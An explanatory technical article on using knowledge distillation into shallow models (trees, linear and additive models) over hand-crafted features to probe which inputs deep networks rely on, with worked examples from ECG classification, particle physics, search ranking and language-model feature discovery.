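# Distilling deep networks into shallow models on hand-crafted features to find important inputs

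## What the method does and which questions it can answer

A deep neural network computes its outputs through many learned operations that nobody can interpret directly. One way to study such a network is to train a much simpler model to reproduce its outputs, using only input features that people designed and understand, and then inspect the simple model to see which features seem to matter. The training step is called knowledge distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, instead of or along with the true labels.

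An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a voltage trace. Doctors use it to detect atrial fibrillation, a common disorder in which the upper chambers of the heart beat chaotically. Suppose a hospital has a deep network that classifies each raw trace as atrial fibrillation, some other disorder, or normal rhythm. *Artificial intelligence-powered advancements in atrial fibrillation diagnostics* (2025), a systematic review, describes a roughly similar network from 2020 that Zhu and colleagues developed on 180,112 ECGs. It diagnosed 658 of 828 new recordings correctly, while physicians with more than 12 years of experience averaged 621. To find out what the hospital network's answers are based on, an analyst computes from each trace a dozen quantities that any cardiologist would recognise, then trains a small decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no tests on those quantities)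 to copy the network's answers. This example is put together from real parts but is not a published experiment.

The network, called the teacher, takes the raw ECG trace as input. The tree, called the student, takes hand-crafted features, which are quantities that a computer calculates from the raw input by a rule that a person wrote and can explain. In *Using deep networks for scientific discovery in physiological signals*, each recording that Beer, Eini-Porat and colleagues (2020) prepared for such a network is a string of 5,400 voltage samples. They had fifteen hand-crafted features. Eight describe the spacing of the heartbeats, and seven describe the P-wave, a small bump that comes before each beat in a healthy heart and is usually missing in atrial fibrillation. One of the spacing features, pNN50, is the fraction of beat-to-beat intervals that differ from the previous interval by more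 than 50 milliseconds, so irregular beating raises it. ECG machines used written rules of this sort long before deep learning. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* gives the example of a machine that measures the PR interval and diagnoses first-degree heart block whenever the interval exceeds 200 milliseconds. A deep network instead forms its own unwritten criteria from thousands of examples.

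For each trace the teacher produces one score per class, the logit, and a last step called the softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the logits are 2 for atrial fibrillation, 1 for another disorder and 0 for normal rhythm, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The analyst trains the student on this full set of probabilities, called the soft target. A plain label would give only the most probable class, but the soft target also shows that the teacher gave "other disorder" nearly three times the probability of "normal". *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) argued that these small probabilities contain much of what a network has learned about how to generalise. For example, a network that recognises a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times larger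 than the probability it gives "carrot".

The transfer set is the traces on which the analyst queries the teacher. They don't need a doctor's diagnosis, because the teacher supplies the targets. Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, which differs from how often the student is correct. If the teacher mistakes a noisy normal trace for atrial fibrillation, a student with perfect fidelity does too. A careful analyst also trains the same kind of tree on the same dozen features, with the doctors' diagnoses as targets instead of the teacher's outputs. This label-trained baseline shows what the tree would have looked like without the teacher.

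### Three questions about a feature

Once the tree is ready, the analyst reads off each feature's importance, a number that states how much a model's output depends on the feature, under a stated definition. Say that pNN50 comes out on top. It is tempting to tell the hospital that the network detects atrial fibrillation by irregular heartbeats. But "pNN50 is important" might be an answer to any of these questions:

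1. Which features predict the true label?
2. Which features predict the teacher's output?
3. Which features does the teacher compute and use?

Finding which features predict the true label, such as a heart diagnosis, requires no teacher network. For example, *Optimized Hybrid Feature Engineering for Resource-Efficient Arrhythmia Detection in ECG Signals* (2026) trains simple classifiers on hand-crafted ECG features to detect abnormal heartbeats. Its decision tree relied most on PageRank, a measure from graph theory, while signal strength between 5 and 15 hertz was among the top features of its linear models. So even without a deep network, the features that look important depend on the model. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) treat it as a general fact that many models can reach nearly the same accuracy while relying on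 different features. An accurate teacher therefore may not use the same features as an accurate tree.

Distillation trains the student on the teacher's outputs instead of the labels, so it can show directly which features predict those outputs. These can differ from the features that predict the labels, and analysts are often looking for that difference. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* describes physicians' worry that such networks' predictions may rely on recording artefacts or quirks of one dataset. For example, a teacher might learn to associate electrical hum from one brand of recorder with atrial fibrillation. On a transfer set where the brand is unrelated to the diagnosis, a feature that measures hum will help a student predict the teacher's output but won't help the baseline trained on labels.

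The tree is weaker evidence about the teacher's decision mechanism, the internal computation that takes it from input to output, because features are often correlated. In atrial fibrillation, for example, the beats become irregular and the P-waves vanish at the same time. If a teacher detected only P-waves, its outputs would still rise and fall with pNN50, and a tree with pNN50 at its root could match it closely, although the teacher never measured an interval between beats. Finding out whether the teacher uses the intervals or only the P-waves requires an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or a network to see whether the output changes. One could even out the spacing of the beats in the trace, leave every P-wave as it was, and run the teacher again. Beer and colleagues tried something related, training networks to do without one group of features or the other. *A Survey on Interpretability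 in Visual Recognition* (2025) likewise rates intervention as more direct evidence of causal influence than association.

Showing that a network can compute a feature does not show that it uses the feature to classify. *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* (2021) trained a network that predicts several standard ECG measurements with low error. This shows that a network can compute them, but not whether a rhythm classifier does. Barmak, Krak and colleagues (2024), in *Toward explainable deep learning in healthcare through transition matrix and user-friendly features*, came closer to showing use by fitting a linear map from the next-to-last layer of an arrhythmia network to expert-defined features. Where such a map works, the information is present in the network, but the final layer might not use it.

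A student can rank features differently from its teacher. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network to run a simulated power grid with 14 substations by choosing among 219 switching actions, then distilled it into a decision tree with 100 leaves that received the same inputs. On test states, the tree picked the teacher's first choice 78.3% of the time. The researchers then measured feature importance in both models by shuffling one input at a time and recording how much the result changed. The teacher depended mainly on how heavily loaded the power lines were, while the tree depended mainly on which busbar (a shared conductor inside a substation) each element was connected to. An engineer who read only the tree would therefore have misidentified the inputs that mattered most to the teacher.

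The case has weaknesses. Two actions made up a large share of the teacher's choices in critical states, which makes agreement easier, and the tree still missed the teacher's first choice in more than a fifth of states. Dmitruka and Freivalds also warn that shuffling can mislead when inputs are correlated. But *Transferring Visual Explanations* (2026) supports the same conclusion in a different field. It distilled a 152-layer image network into a 34-layer one under five training settings. In all five, the student's fine-grained attribution, a pixel-level map of what mattered in the image, scored below that of the small network trained without distillation. The coarser pattern of where the teacher focused transferred more readily. There is little reason to expect a tree to inherit the fine detail if a deep student of the same family does not.

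The usual definitions blur the difference between mimicking a network's outputs and identifying what influences them. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) defines model distillation as training a transparent model to mimic a network's input-output behaviour, and adds that this model is meant to identify the decision rules or input features that influence the network's outputs. We can measure how well the model mimics the network, but the claim that it identifies those rules or features is a hope about the network's mechanism. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), where the opaque model is an ensemble of trees, turns this hope into a rule that one can interpret the simple model in place of the complex one if the two are highly similar. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) is more careful in the parallel case of a simple model that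 stands in for a physical simulator. It treats the explanations as describing the simple model, and as informative about the simulator only where the simple model is accurate.

*Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) goes further and claims that any simple explanation of a truly complex model is unfaithful to it. This is hard to dispute for explanations of the whole mechanism, but it seems too strong for claims about single features. A simple statement such as "the output does not change when the P-waves are removed" can be exactly true of a very complicated network, though establishing it requires an experiment on the network.

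### What the student takes as input

The power-grid tree received the same variables as its teacher. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015) also gave student and teacher the same variables in *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*. They trained deep networks on the records of 398 children with respiratory failure, then trained boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees) to copy the networks' scores. For the trees, they flattened each patient's record into 109 numbers. When the two models share inputs, any feature that matters to the student was at least available to the teacher, and one can shuffle its values in both models and compare the effects.

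The heart-rhythm tree uses pNN50, but the teacher receives only 5,400 voltages from which pNN50 could be computed, so there is no pNN50 input to shuffle. To test pNN50 on the teacher, an analyst has to alter the trace so that pNN50 changes and as little else as possible does, which is much harder. Low fidelity also becomes ambiguous. A poor match means that the student is too simple or badly trained when it shares the teacher's inputs, but with hand-crafted features it may also mean that the dozen features leave out something the teacher uses.

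*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how large that gap can get. The teacher was an image network that recognises scenes, and the student was a linear model on 112 attributes such as sky, floor and tree. Human annotators had marked the attributes on each image, so these are not hand-crafted features in the strict sense, but the teacher did not receive them either. When the teacher only had to separate indoor from outdoor scenes, the student needed six attributes to reproduce 95.7% of its outputs. With sixteen scene categories, the figure fell to 46.2%. To estimate how much of the shortfall came from the choice of attributes, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted another linear model to the teacher's own internal features on the same images, which reached 78.0%. The difference of about 32 percentage points is a rough measure of the information in the teacher's features that the attributes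 missed.

One can also train a tree on the network's internal features, as *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) does. This tree is closer to the network's mechanism, but its inputs are neuron activations, which someone then has to interpret.

### Replacing a network and explaining it

Much of the work on distillation is meant to produce smaller models, not to explain the large ones. In a typical example, *Enhancing deep learning models for time series classification via knowledge distillation* (2026) trains a smaller network because large ones are too slow and use too much memory for embedded devices. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) presents the field mainly as a way to get models that run on limited hardware, and notes that copying a teacher's final predictions gives no insight into its intermediate layers.

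A student meant for use should do the task well, while a student meant as an explanation should reproduce the teacher's behavior, including its errors. In 100 simulated runs of up to three weeks, Dmitruka and Freivalds's tree kept the grid going to the end in 59, compared with 37 for its teacher. This is good news for a grid operator looking for a controller, but anyone using the tree to understand the teacher has reason for caution, because the tree is doing something the teacher does not do. The choice of training targets also depends on the student's purpose. Hinton and colleagues found that adding the true labels to the soft targets helped, because a small student that cannot match the teacher exactly then errs toward the correct answer. A student meant as an explanation should not be biased in that direction either.

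A readable student can also replace the network, so readability alone doesn't show that a student is meant to explain it. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), Frosst and Hinton train a tree that copies the network's input-output function but, in their words, "works in a completely different way". The tree takes the network's place at test time, so the decisions one can explain are the tree's. This use fits Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument, which *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) takes up, that after-the-fact explanations of opaque models are often unreliable where the stakes are high, and that one should use a readable model in the first place. A hospital needs to know how the network works if it keeps using it, but not if it replaces it with the tree.

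### Origins

In the 1990s, researchers extracted if-then rules and decision trees from trained networks to explain them. Craven and Shavlik's Trepan algorithm, from the middle of that decade, grew a tree by using the network to label examples. Compression became a second aim in 2006 with *Model compression*, in which Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil trained one small model to stand in for a large collection of models. Hinton and colleagues built on that work in 2015 to make models easier to deploy. They named the method distillation and popularised soft targets. In one test, they distilled ten speech-recognition networks into a single network that classified 60.8% of audio frames correctly, compared with 61.1% for the ten together and 58.9% for a single network trained in the ordinary way.

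In the same year, Che and colleagues returned to using the technique for readability, choosing boosted trees as students because clinicians could inspect them. Surveys soon treated the approach as a separate category of explanation method, and *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) lists their study under "proxy". *Teaching the Teacher* (2025) distils networks into readable algebraic formulas and states that compression is not the aim. The formula is still meant to replace the network, however, as a transparent model with the same predictive power.

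## Choosing the hand-crafted features

A student can assign importance only to features that the analyst supplied. Suppose the analyst studying the heart-rhythm network supplies the eight features that describe beat spacing but forgets the seven that describe the P-wave. If the teacher relies on P-waves, the tree will assign their importance to pNN50, which is correlated with them. Better training can't fix this, because the tree doesn't receive the P-wave features as input. A statistical test can sometimes show that something is missing, but not what.

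### What a good list needs

Most importantly, the feature list should cover everything the teacher could plausibly use, which is more than a specialist would use for the same task. For example, no clinical list includes recorder hum, but an analyst who suspects that the teacher uses it has to include it.

A list should also contain little redundancy. If two features carry nearly the same information, the student can use either one, and a small change in the training data may change which one it uses. *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (Lyu, Roy and colleagues, 2024) found a lot of redundancy in standard datasets for search ranking. When the selection method could pick different features for each document, fewer than ten per document were enough for nearly optimal rankings. A single selection for all documents needed about 30% of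 the features. If a model can do without most of its inputs, several different short lists may work equally well, so the list that one student picks is weak evidence about which inputs matter to the teacher.

Deleting redundant features before training can reduce coverage, because a deleted feature may be the one the teacher uses. A correlated feature that remains will then appear important in its place. It is safer to keep both and report the importance of the correlated group as a whole.

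Experts should also agree on what a feature means. The arrhythmia tree that relied on PageRank is easy to read, but few cardiologists could explain what a high PageRank implies about a heart. Experts disagree even about familiar findings. In *LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2026), three gastroenterologists independently judged how the findings in 13 published patient cases bore on the possible diagnoses, and their agreement score was only 0.635. If a student gives weight to a finding that specialists interpret differently, the specialists will also draw different conclusions about the teacher.

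Finally, a computer must be able to calculate the feature reliably from the raw input. To compute pNN50, a program must first find every heartbeat. If beats arrive every 800 milliseconds and the program misses one, it records an interval of 1,600 milliseconds, which differs from both neighbouring intervals by far more than 50 milliseconds. This raises pNN50 even though the heart is beating regularly. A deep network that reads the same trace may not make this mistake, and the student will then match it poorly for a reason unrelated to irregular beating. Radiomic features, which measure tumours on medical scans, have similar problems.

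### Expert lists and readable subsets

The simplest option is a list of features that specialists already use, such as the fifteen ECG features. These have names, known normal ranges and published research behind them, so a clinician can interpret the student's result immediately. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verifying that a model has learned an expected concept from discovering an unexpected one. A fixed list is suited to verification. If the teacher has found something new, a student limited to the list can only match the teacher poorly, or match it well for the wrong reason.

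Sometimes the teacher already receives many computed features, and the analyst can keep the readable ones. Singh and Anand (2016), in *Posthoc Interpretability of Learning to Rank Models using Secondary Training Data*, tried this with search rankers. Their data came from 30,000 queries to Microsoft's search engine, with 132 features for each query-document pair. They trained two teachers, RankNet and LambdaMART, on all the features for 5,000 of the queries. RankNet is a neural network that learns from pairs of documents. LambdaMART is an ensemble of decision trees that learns from whole result lists, so only half of the study concerns a neural teacher.

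The students were tree-based rankers. To make the training targets, Singh and Anand had the teacher rank the documents for each new query, then gave the top five the highest relevance grade, the next five the second highest, and so on. One set of students received all the features, and the other received 24 that the researchers thought a user could understand. These ranged from whether the query words occur in the document to TF-IDF scores, which give a word more weight if it is rare in other documents. The researchers chose the 24 by their own judgement and left studying different user groups for later.

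They measured fidelity with Kendall's τ, which is the share of document pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. These are the results for students trained on 15,000 queries:

| Teacher | Student's features | τ, whole ranking | τ, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankNet | all 132 | 0.742 | 0.717 |
| RankNet | 24 readable | 0.428 | 0.218 |
| LambdaMART | all 132 | 0.737 | 0.495 |
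| LambdaMART | 24 readable | 0.440 | 0.152 |

If no documents tie, a τ of 0.74 means that student and teacher order 87% of document pairs the same way, and a τ of 0.43 means they agree on about 71%. For each teacher, both students were tree models trained on the same queries, so the drop comes from the features. More data did not help much. With RankNet as the teacher, τ for the 24 features stayed between 0.40 and 0.46 as the training set grew from 100 queries to 15,000. If Lyu and colleagues' estimate of 30% carries over, the shortfall is not very surprising, because 24 features are only 18% of the total and Singh and Anand picked them for readability.

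The 24-feature student of RankNet had almost the same precision in the top ten as its teacher, 0.557, even though the two ordered those documents very differently. An analyst who checked only precision would have thought the 24 features were good enough. Singh and Anand describe some of their students as faithful, but top-ten τ never exceeded 0.34 for the readable features, which is too low to justify that description.

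### Searching a large library with the teacher's help

An analyst can write down thousands of candidate features and use the teacher to choose among them. *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space* (Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson, 2021) developed this approach for particle physics. Proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce jets, narrow sprays of particles. A fast-moving W boson often decays into a jet with two clusters of energy, while a jet from a single quark or gluon usually has one. The teacher was a convolutional network that separated the two kinds of jet. It received each jet as a 32-by-32 image whose pixels recorded the momentum in each direction. The dataset had five million simulated collisions, half of them with W bosons.

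The candidates were energy flow polynomials, a family of formulas that add up momenta and angles over the cells of the detector. One of the simplest is

$$\sum_a \sum_b z_a^{\kappa}\, z_b^{\kappa}\, \theta_{ab}^{\beta}$$

where $z_a$ is the fraction of the jet's momentum in cell $a$ and $\theta_{ab}$ is the angular distance between cells $a$ and $b$. Each formula corresponds to a graph, with a dot for every sum and a line for every angle, and larger graphs combine more cells at once. The exponent $\kappa$ sets how much energetic particles count: at 2 they dominate, and at 0 every particle counts equally. A small $\beta$ makes the formula more sensitive to particles that are close together. Faucett and colleagues applied 15 combinations of $\kappa$ and $\beta$ to 509 graphs and removed the duplicates, which left 7,545 candidates.

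To compare a candidate with the network, they needed a measure that ignores scale. A jet's mass in physical units and a network's score between 0 and 1 can separate jets identically although their numbers look nothing alike. So they compared how two functions $f$ and $g$ order a pair of jets $x$ and $x'$:

$$\mathrm{DO}[f,g](x,x') = \Theta\big((f(x)-f(x'))\,(g(x)-g(x'))\big)$$

$\Theta$ is 1 for a positive number and 0 for a negative one. If the network scores one jet 0.9 and another 0.4, and the first jet is also heavier, then the network and the mass agree on this pair and the decision ordering is 1. The average decision ordering (ADO) is the average over all pairs made of one W jet and one background jet:

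$$\mathrm{ADO}[f,g] = \int dx\,dx'\; p_{\mathrm{sig}}(x)\,p_{\mathrm{bkg}}(x')\;\mathrm{DO}[f,g](x,x')$$

An ADO of 1 means the two functions order every pair the same way, including the pairs they both get wrong, and 0.5 means they are unrelated. Values below 0.5 are subtracted from 1, because the sign of an observable is arbitrary. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that a classifier ranks a random W jet above a random background jet. The ADO is very similar, but it compares the classifier with another classifier instead of with the truth.

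The search repeats four steps:

1. Train a student on the observables chosen so far.
2. Collect the pairs of jets that the student and the network order differently.
3. On those pairs only, compute the ADO between the network and every candidate, and add the candidate with the highest value.
4. Retrain the student with the new observable, and repeat until its ADO with the network is as close to 1 as desired.

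Using only misordered pairs in step 3 reduces redundancy. A candidate that duplicates the student's existing features may agree with the network on most pairs, but it helps little on the pairs the student still misorders.

The student in this study was a network with three hidden layers of 300 units each. It was trained on the true labels, and the teacher influenced only the choice of observables, so the student is not a distilled model. It is readable because its list of inputs is short.

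#### What the search found

Faucett and colleagues first started from a fixed list of six observables that jet physicists already used. A student with these six had an AUC of 0.9504, compared with 0.9531 for the convolutional network, and an ADO of 0.971 with the network. The search then picked a seventh observable with $\kappa = 2$ and $\beta = 1/2$, which combines four cells at a time and emphasises energetic particles at small angles. It raised the student's AUC to 0.9528, matching the network's to within the measurement error. But the ADO stayed at 0.971, so the student still ordered about 3% of pairs differently from the network. Two copies of the network trained from different random starting points would also order some pairs differently, and their rate of disagreement would be the fair comparison for the student's.

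In a second experiment they started from only the jet's mass and its transverse momentum, the part of its momentum at right angles to the beam. Performance and agreement rose as follows:

| Step | Observable added | ADO with network | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | mass and transverse momentum | 0.926 | 0.9119 |
| 1 | energetic particles at small angles ($\kappa=2$, $\beta=1/2$) | 0.957 | 0.9382 |
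| 2 | low-energy particles at wide angles ($\kappa=0$, $\beta=2$) | 0.967 | 0.9458 |
| 3 | number of particles ($\kappa=0$) | 0.969 | 0.9476 |
| 4 | momentum-weighted angular spread ($\kappa=1$, $\beta=1/2$) | 0.971 | 0.9487 |
| 5 | sum of inverse momentum fractions ($\kappa=-1$) | 0.971 | 0.9504 |
| 6 | structure in at least four directions ($\kappa=1$, $\beta=1/2$) | 0.973 | 0.9523 |
| 7 | angular spread weighted towards low-energy particles ($\kappa=-1$, $\beta=1/2$) | 0.974 | 0.9528 |

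The paper's table gives the starting ADO as 0.926, but its text gives 0.915. The selection stopped at seven because the AUC then matched the network's. Most of the gain in agreement came from the first two additions, and the last added less than 0.001.

After five additions, the student had the same AUC as the one built on the six standard observables, and the same ADO to three decimals. The two lists have little in common apart from the mass. Four of the six standard observables are ratios built to detect two clusters of energy, and the search selected none of the graphs underlying them. Since two quite different lists reproduced the network about equally well, neither can be treated as the list of what the network computes.

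The choice of a single observable was just as poorly determined. When the researchers ranked candidates for the seventh place in the first experiment, the top ten had ADOs between 0.618 and 0.621 on the misordered pairs, and these differences were smaller than the statistical error. The number of particles in the jet, a quantity every jet physicist knows, ranked third. Adding it instead of the top-ranked observable gave an AUC of 0.9525. Faucett and colleagues suggest that describing either W jets or the background more sharply would improve the classifier, and that both move the decisions similarly. An analyst who reported only the top-ranked observable would have told physicists that the network's advantage came from a new and exotic quantity, although a simple particle count explains it almost as well.

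#### What the search depends on

The library still limits what the search can find. Theorists prefer observables that barely change when a particle emits another of very low energy or splits into two parallel ones, because they can calculate such observables from first principles. In this library, those are the candidates with $\kappa = 1$. A library restricted to them would have contained nothing that closed the gap, because the best of them ranked only 5,531st among candidates for the seventh feature and raised the AUC to 0.9507.

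But the convolutional network is formally insensitive to soft and parallel splitting, as Faucett and colleagues point out in a footnote. Expressing what it does in clean observables would take formulas with up to as many terms as the image has pixels. The $\kappa = 2$ observable matches the network's decisions compactly but lacks this insensitivity, so it is better described as a convenient substitute for the network's computation than as a part of it.

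The make-up of the library also affects which observables the search picks. The library contained four times as many candidates with other values of $\kappa$ as with $\kappa = 1$, so chance alone would favour them, and Faucett and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation for their result. The search also picks one observable at a time, so it can miss two that are useful only together. It cannot find a ratio of two formulas unless the library already contains that ratio.

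To test whether the teacher network was needed, the researchers repeated the search with the true labels as the guide, choosing the observable that best sorted the pairs the student got wrong. This worked better in the first round, but after seven rounds the AUC had not risen above 0.951. Some W jets look exactly like background, so even a perfect classifier misorders some pairs, and the label-guided search wasted effort trying to sort them. The teacher's ordering helps because it shows which pairs can be sorted. The researchers also tried retraining the student with each candidate before choosing one, using a reduced library of 486 candidates. This search needed six polynomials instead of seven to match the network, but the network-guided search finished before it had completed its first round.

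*Learning to Identify Electrons* (2020) also applied the method to a convolutional network that recognises electrons, and stopped adding features when either the ADO or the AUC levelled off. *Feature Selection with Distance Correlation* (Das, Kasieczka and Shih, 2022) used distance correlation, a different measure of dependence, to select from over 7,000 energy flow polynomials. Ten features were enough to match the performance of much deeper networks. However, as the jet study's seventh observable shows, a short list can match a network's performance and still leave some of its decisions unexplained.

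### Features proposed by language models

Essays and customer complaints have no feature library comparable to the energy flow polynomials used in physics. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) use a language model to propose the features. They show the model two items at a time and ask how the items differ and which has more of each quality, because asking what varies across a whole dataset tends to miss differences. A second language model call groups differently worded answers into shared features.

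The answers are noisy, so a statistical model combines them. It gives each item $i$ a hidden score on each feature $k$. For a comparison in which the scores differ by $\Delta_k$,

$$P(\text{model cites } k) = \sigma\big(f(\Delta_k) + \gamma_k\big), \qquad P(\text{first item wins} \mid \text{cited}) = \sigma(\Delta_k + \beta)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $f$ grows with the size of the gap in either direction. The term $\gamma_k$ accounts for the language model mentioning some features more often than others, and $\beta$ accounts for its bias toward whichever item comes first. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the exponent in the jet formulas.) A feature that the language model doesn't mention also provides evidence, because it probably differs little between the two items. A final check discards features whose scores are too uncertain.

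To test whether their pairwise method finds true features, Arnaudo and colleagues generated 200 cover letters for a security engineering job and planted 16 relevant qualities in them, such as years of experience, education level and open-source work. The method recovered all 16. GPT-5.4, prompted directly with all the letters at once, recovered 13. It still recovered 13 when the scoring step was repeated until the two methods cost about the same, so it had failed to propose the other three qualities. Each method reported 21 features, of which 16 tracked a single planted quality for the pairwise method and 13 did for direct prompting. The pairwise method cost $3.45 and direct prompting cost $0.26.

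This test favours the method, because a language model wrote the letters and the planted qualities were nearly independent of each other by design, which real features rarely are. The method was also tested on real arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users mark the replies that changed their minds. It found 29 features, such as concrete illustrations and confrontational tone, of which 16 passed the reliability check. A linear classifier on those 16 picked the successful reply in 62.1% of pairs. That is close to the 63.8% for 3,205 hand-engineered features from earlier work, but only 2.8 points above the 59.3% for the length of the reply alone.

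The study also found more redundancy among features proposed without access to the data. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 for persuasion features without showing it any arguments, it gave 16, but their scores varied along only about four independent dimensions. Scores for the 16 reliable features from the pairwise comparisons varied along about eight.

The features on such a list distinguish the items, but the teacher's output may not depend on them. To find features that matter to the teacher, one could combine this method with the jet method by showing the language model pairs that the teacher and the current student order differently, and asking what sets the items in each pair apart. The features are also not fully hand-crafted. People can understand the name "confrontational tone", but another large neural network computes the score without a written rule, so the analyst would be explaining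 one opaque model partly through the outputs of another.

### A model's own reasons as features

If the teacher is a language model, the reasons it gives can serve as the features. In an extension of their method, Arnaudo and colleagues had four language models choose the better of two student essays and name the qualities in which the winner was ahead. They modelled each overall verdict as the sum of the gaps on the named qualities. The models mostly agreed on which qualities mattered, but not on how much. On one set of persuasive essays, the estimated weight of sentence-level control ranged from 0.82 to 2.11 across the models. The reasons also partly reflected how often a model cites each quality in general. Knowing the score gaps improved predictions of which qualities it would cite by only 3% to 23% over assuming that it cites each at its usual rate.

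LAMP, the method that Chen and colleagues tested with the gastroenterologists, builds a separate student for each input. It prompts the language model to classify a text, report a probability and list five reasons with importance weights. It repeats this ten times, and the model merges the resulting 50 reasons into five. LAMP then changes the weights at random and prompts the model with them and the same text to get a new probability. The student is a linear model fitted to predict the probability from the weights. The linear model's coefficients show which of the stated reasons affect the probability and whether they raise or lower it.

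Chen and colleagues applied this to four language models from 2024 and 2025 on film reviews, borderline-harmful prompts and hateful text. The linear models explained between 16% and 42% of the variation in the reported probabilities. The fit was worst where the language model was nearly certain, because its probability hardly varied. In a second test, a language model rewrote the texts to emphasise some reasons and play down others. The linear models predicted the new probabilities with mean squared errors between 0.004 and 0.076, which was better than always predicting the average and, in most cases, better than a similar model based on individual words.

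On the medical cases, the direction of the coefficients agreed with the physicians' expectations at rates between 0.46 and 0.70, depending on the language model. For two of the four models, the coefficients agreed with the physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' outputs are at least as valid as the physicians' own judgements, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from 13 cases and three physicians who often disagreed.

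A more basic problem is that the importance weights LAMP varies are numbers generated by the language model, rather than measurements of the text such as word counts. LAMP edits these weights and puts them back into the model's input. If the model lowers its probability when the acting is given less weight, this shows that it responds consistently to such an instruction, but not that the acting influenced its original answer. The rewriting test is better evidence because it changes the text itself, but a rewrite aimed at one reason can easily change others. Chen and colleagues themselves warn against using the linear model to explain the underlying mechanism. The list is also limited to reasons the language model generates, so if its answers also depend on something missing from the list, such as the length of a review, none of the five coefficients will reveal it.

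## Choosing the kind of shallow model

Even with a complete feature list, the student must be able to combine the features the way the teacher does. Suppose there are two independent features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the teacher outputs their product, which is +1 when the features agree and −1 when they differ.

An additive student sums a separate contribution from each feature. When $x_1$ is +1, the teacher's output is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so it averages 0. The same is true when $x_1$ is −1, and for both values of $x_2$. The additive student with the smallest squared error therefore outputs 0 for every input and explains none of the variance. Someone reading this student would conclude that neither feature matters, although changing either one always flips the teacher's output.

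A decision tree that tests $x_1$ and then $x_2$ has four end points, called leaves, and reproduces the teacher exactly. A linear model on the two features fails, as the additive model does, but becomes exact if the analyst adds the product $x_1x_2$ to the feature list. Because the same list can be adequate for one kind of student and useless for another, an analyst has to choose the features and the model class together.

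The result is more misleading if the data are unbalanced. If $x_2$ is +1 three quarters of the time, the teacher's output averages 0.5 when $x_1$ is +1 and −0.5 when $x_1$ is −1. The best additive student is then $0.5x_1$. It explains 25% of the variance and assigns all the importance to $x_1$, although the teacher's output depends on both features in the same way.

Trees have the opposite weakness. For each kind of student, the table shows the smallest one that reproduces the product and the smallest one that reproduces a teacher counting how many of ten yes-or-no features are "yes".

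| Student | Product of two features | Count over ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | impossible | 10 weights |
| Additive model | impossible | 10 curves |
| Single decision tree | 4 leaves | 1,024 leaves |
| Soft decision tree (tests weighted sums) | 3 leaves | 11 leaves |
| Boosted trees (sum of small trees) | 1 tree with two levels | 10 trees with one test each |

### Linear models

A linear student has one weight per feature:

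$$f(x) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

In a linear model, the weight $w_i$ is the change in output when feature $i$ rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. To compare weights, the analyst must put the features on a common scale. The model can't represent a threshold or an interaction unless the analyst adds it as a feature. A person can read through a few dozen weights, but a student model trained on word counts may have thousands.

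In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) distilled DR-CAML, a network with over six million parameters, into linear models. American hospitals assign each stay a set of billing codes for diagnoses and procedures. DR-CAML reads a discharge summary and gives a probability for each of 8,922 codes. The researchers trained one linear student per code on word counts, with the logarithm of DR-CAML's probability as the target and a penalty that pushed many of the weights to zero. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on the true codes.

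On new summaries, the students' outputs had a correlation of 0.794 with the network's, compared with −0.195 for the label-trained baseline. The students also ranked summaries by the true codes almost as well as the network did, with an AUC, averaged over codes, of 0.901, against 0.906 for the network and 0.596 for the baseline. But they were much worse at predicting which codes the network would assign. Their F1 score, which penalises both missed and false assignments and is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.416, not far above the baseline's 0.353. Wood-Doughty and colleagues call the students quite faithful and suggest that uncalibrated outputs explain some of the low scores against the true codes. The students track the network's rankings well, but the evidence that they reproduce its decisions is weak.

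The students' explanations also scored 65 out of 99 for plausibility, compared with 48 for the network's own, though a classifier judged plausibility instead of clinicians. A plausible explanation can still miss what the network does. In a word-count model, "pneumonia" contributes the same amount in "no pneumonia" as in "pneumonia, no fever", while a network that processes phrases can distinguish the two. As in the product example, one word reverses the effect of another.

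### Additive models

An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

$$\hat F(x) = h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i)$$

Each feature's curve $h_i$ can bend, level off or jump at a threshold, and a person reads the model as one graph per feature. Vidal and Ferry note that such models deliberately leave out interactions between features. Hospital scoring systems, which add up points for each measurement, are a simple version.

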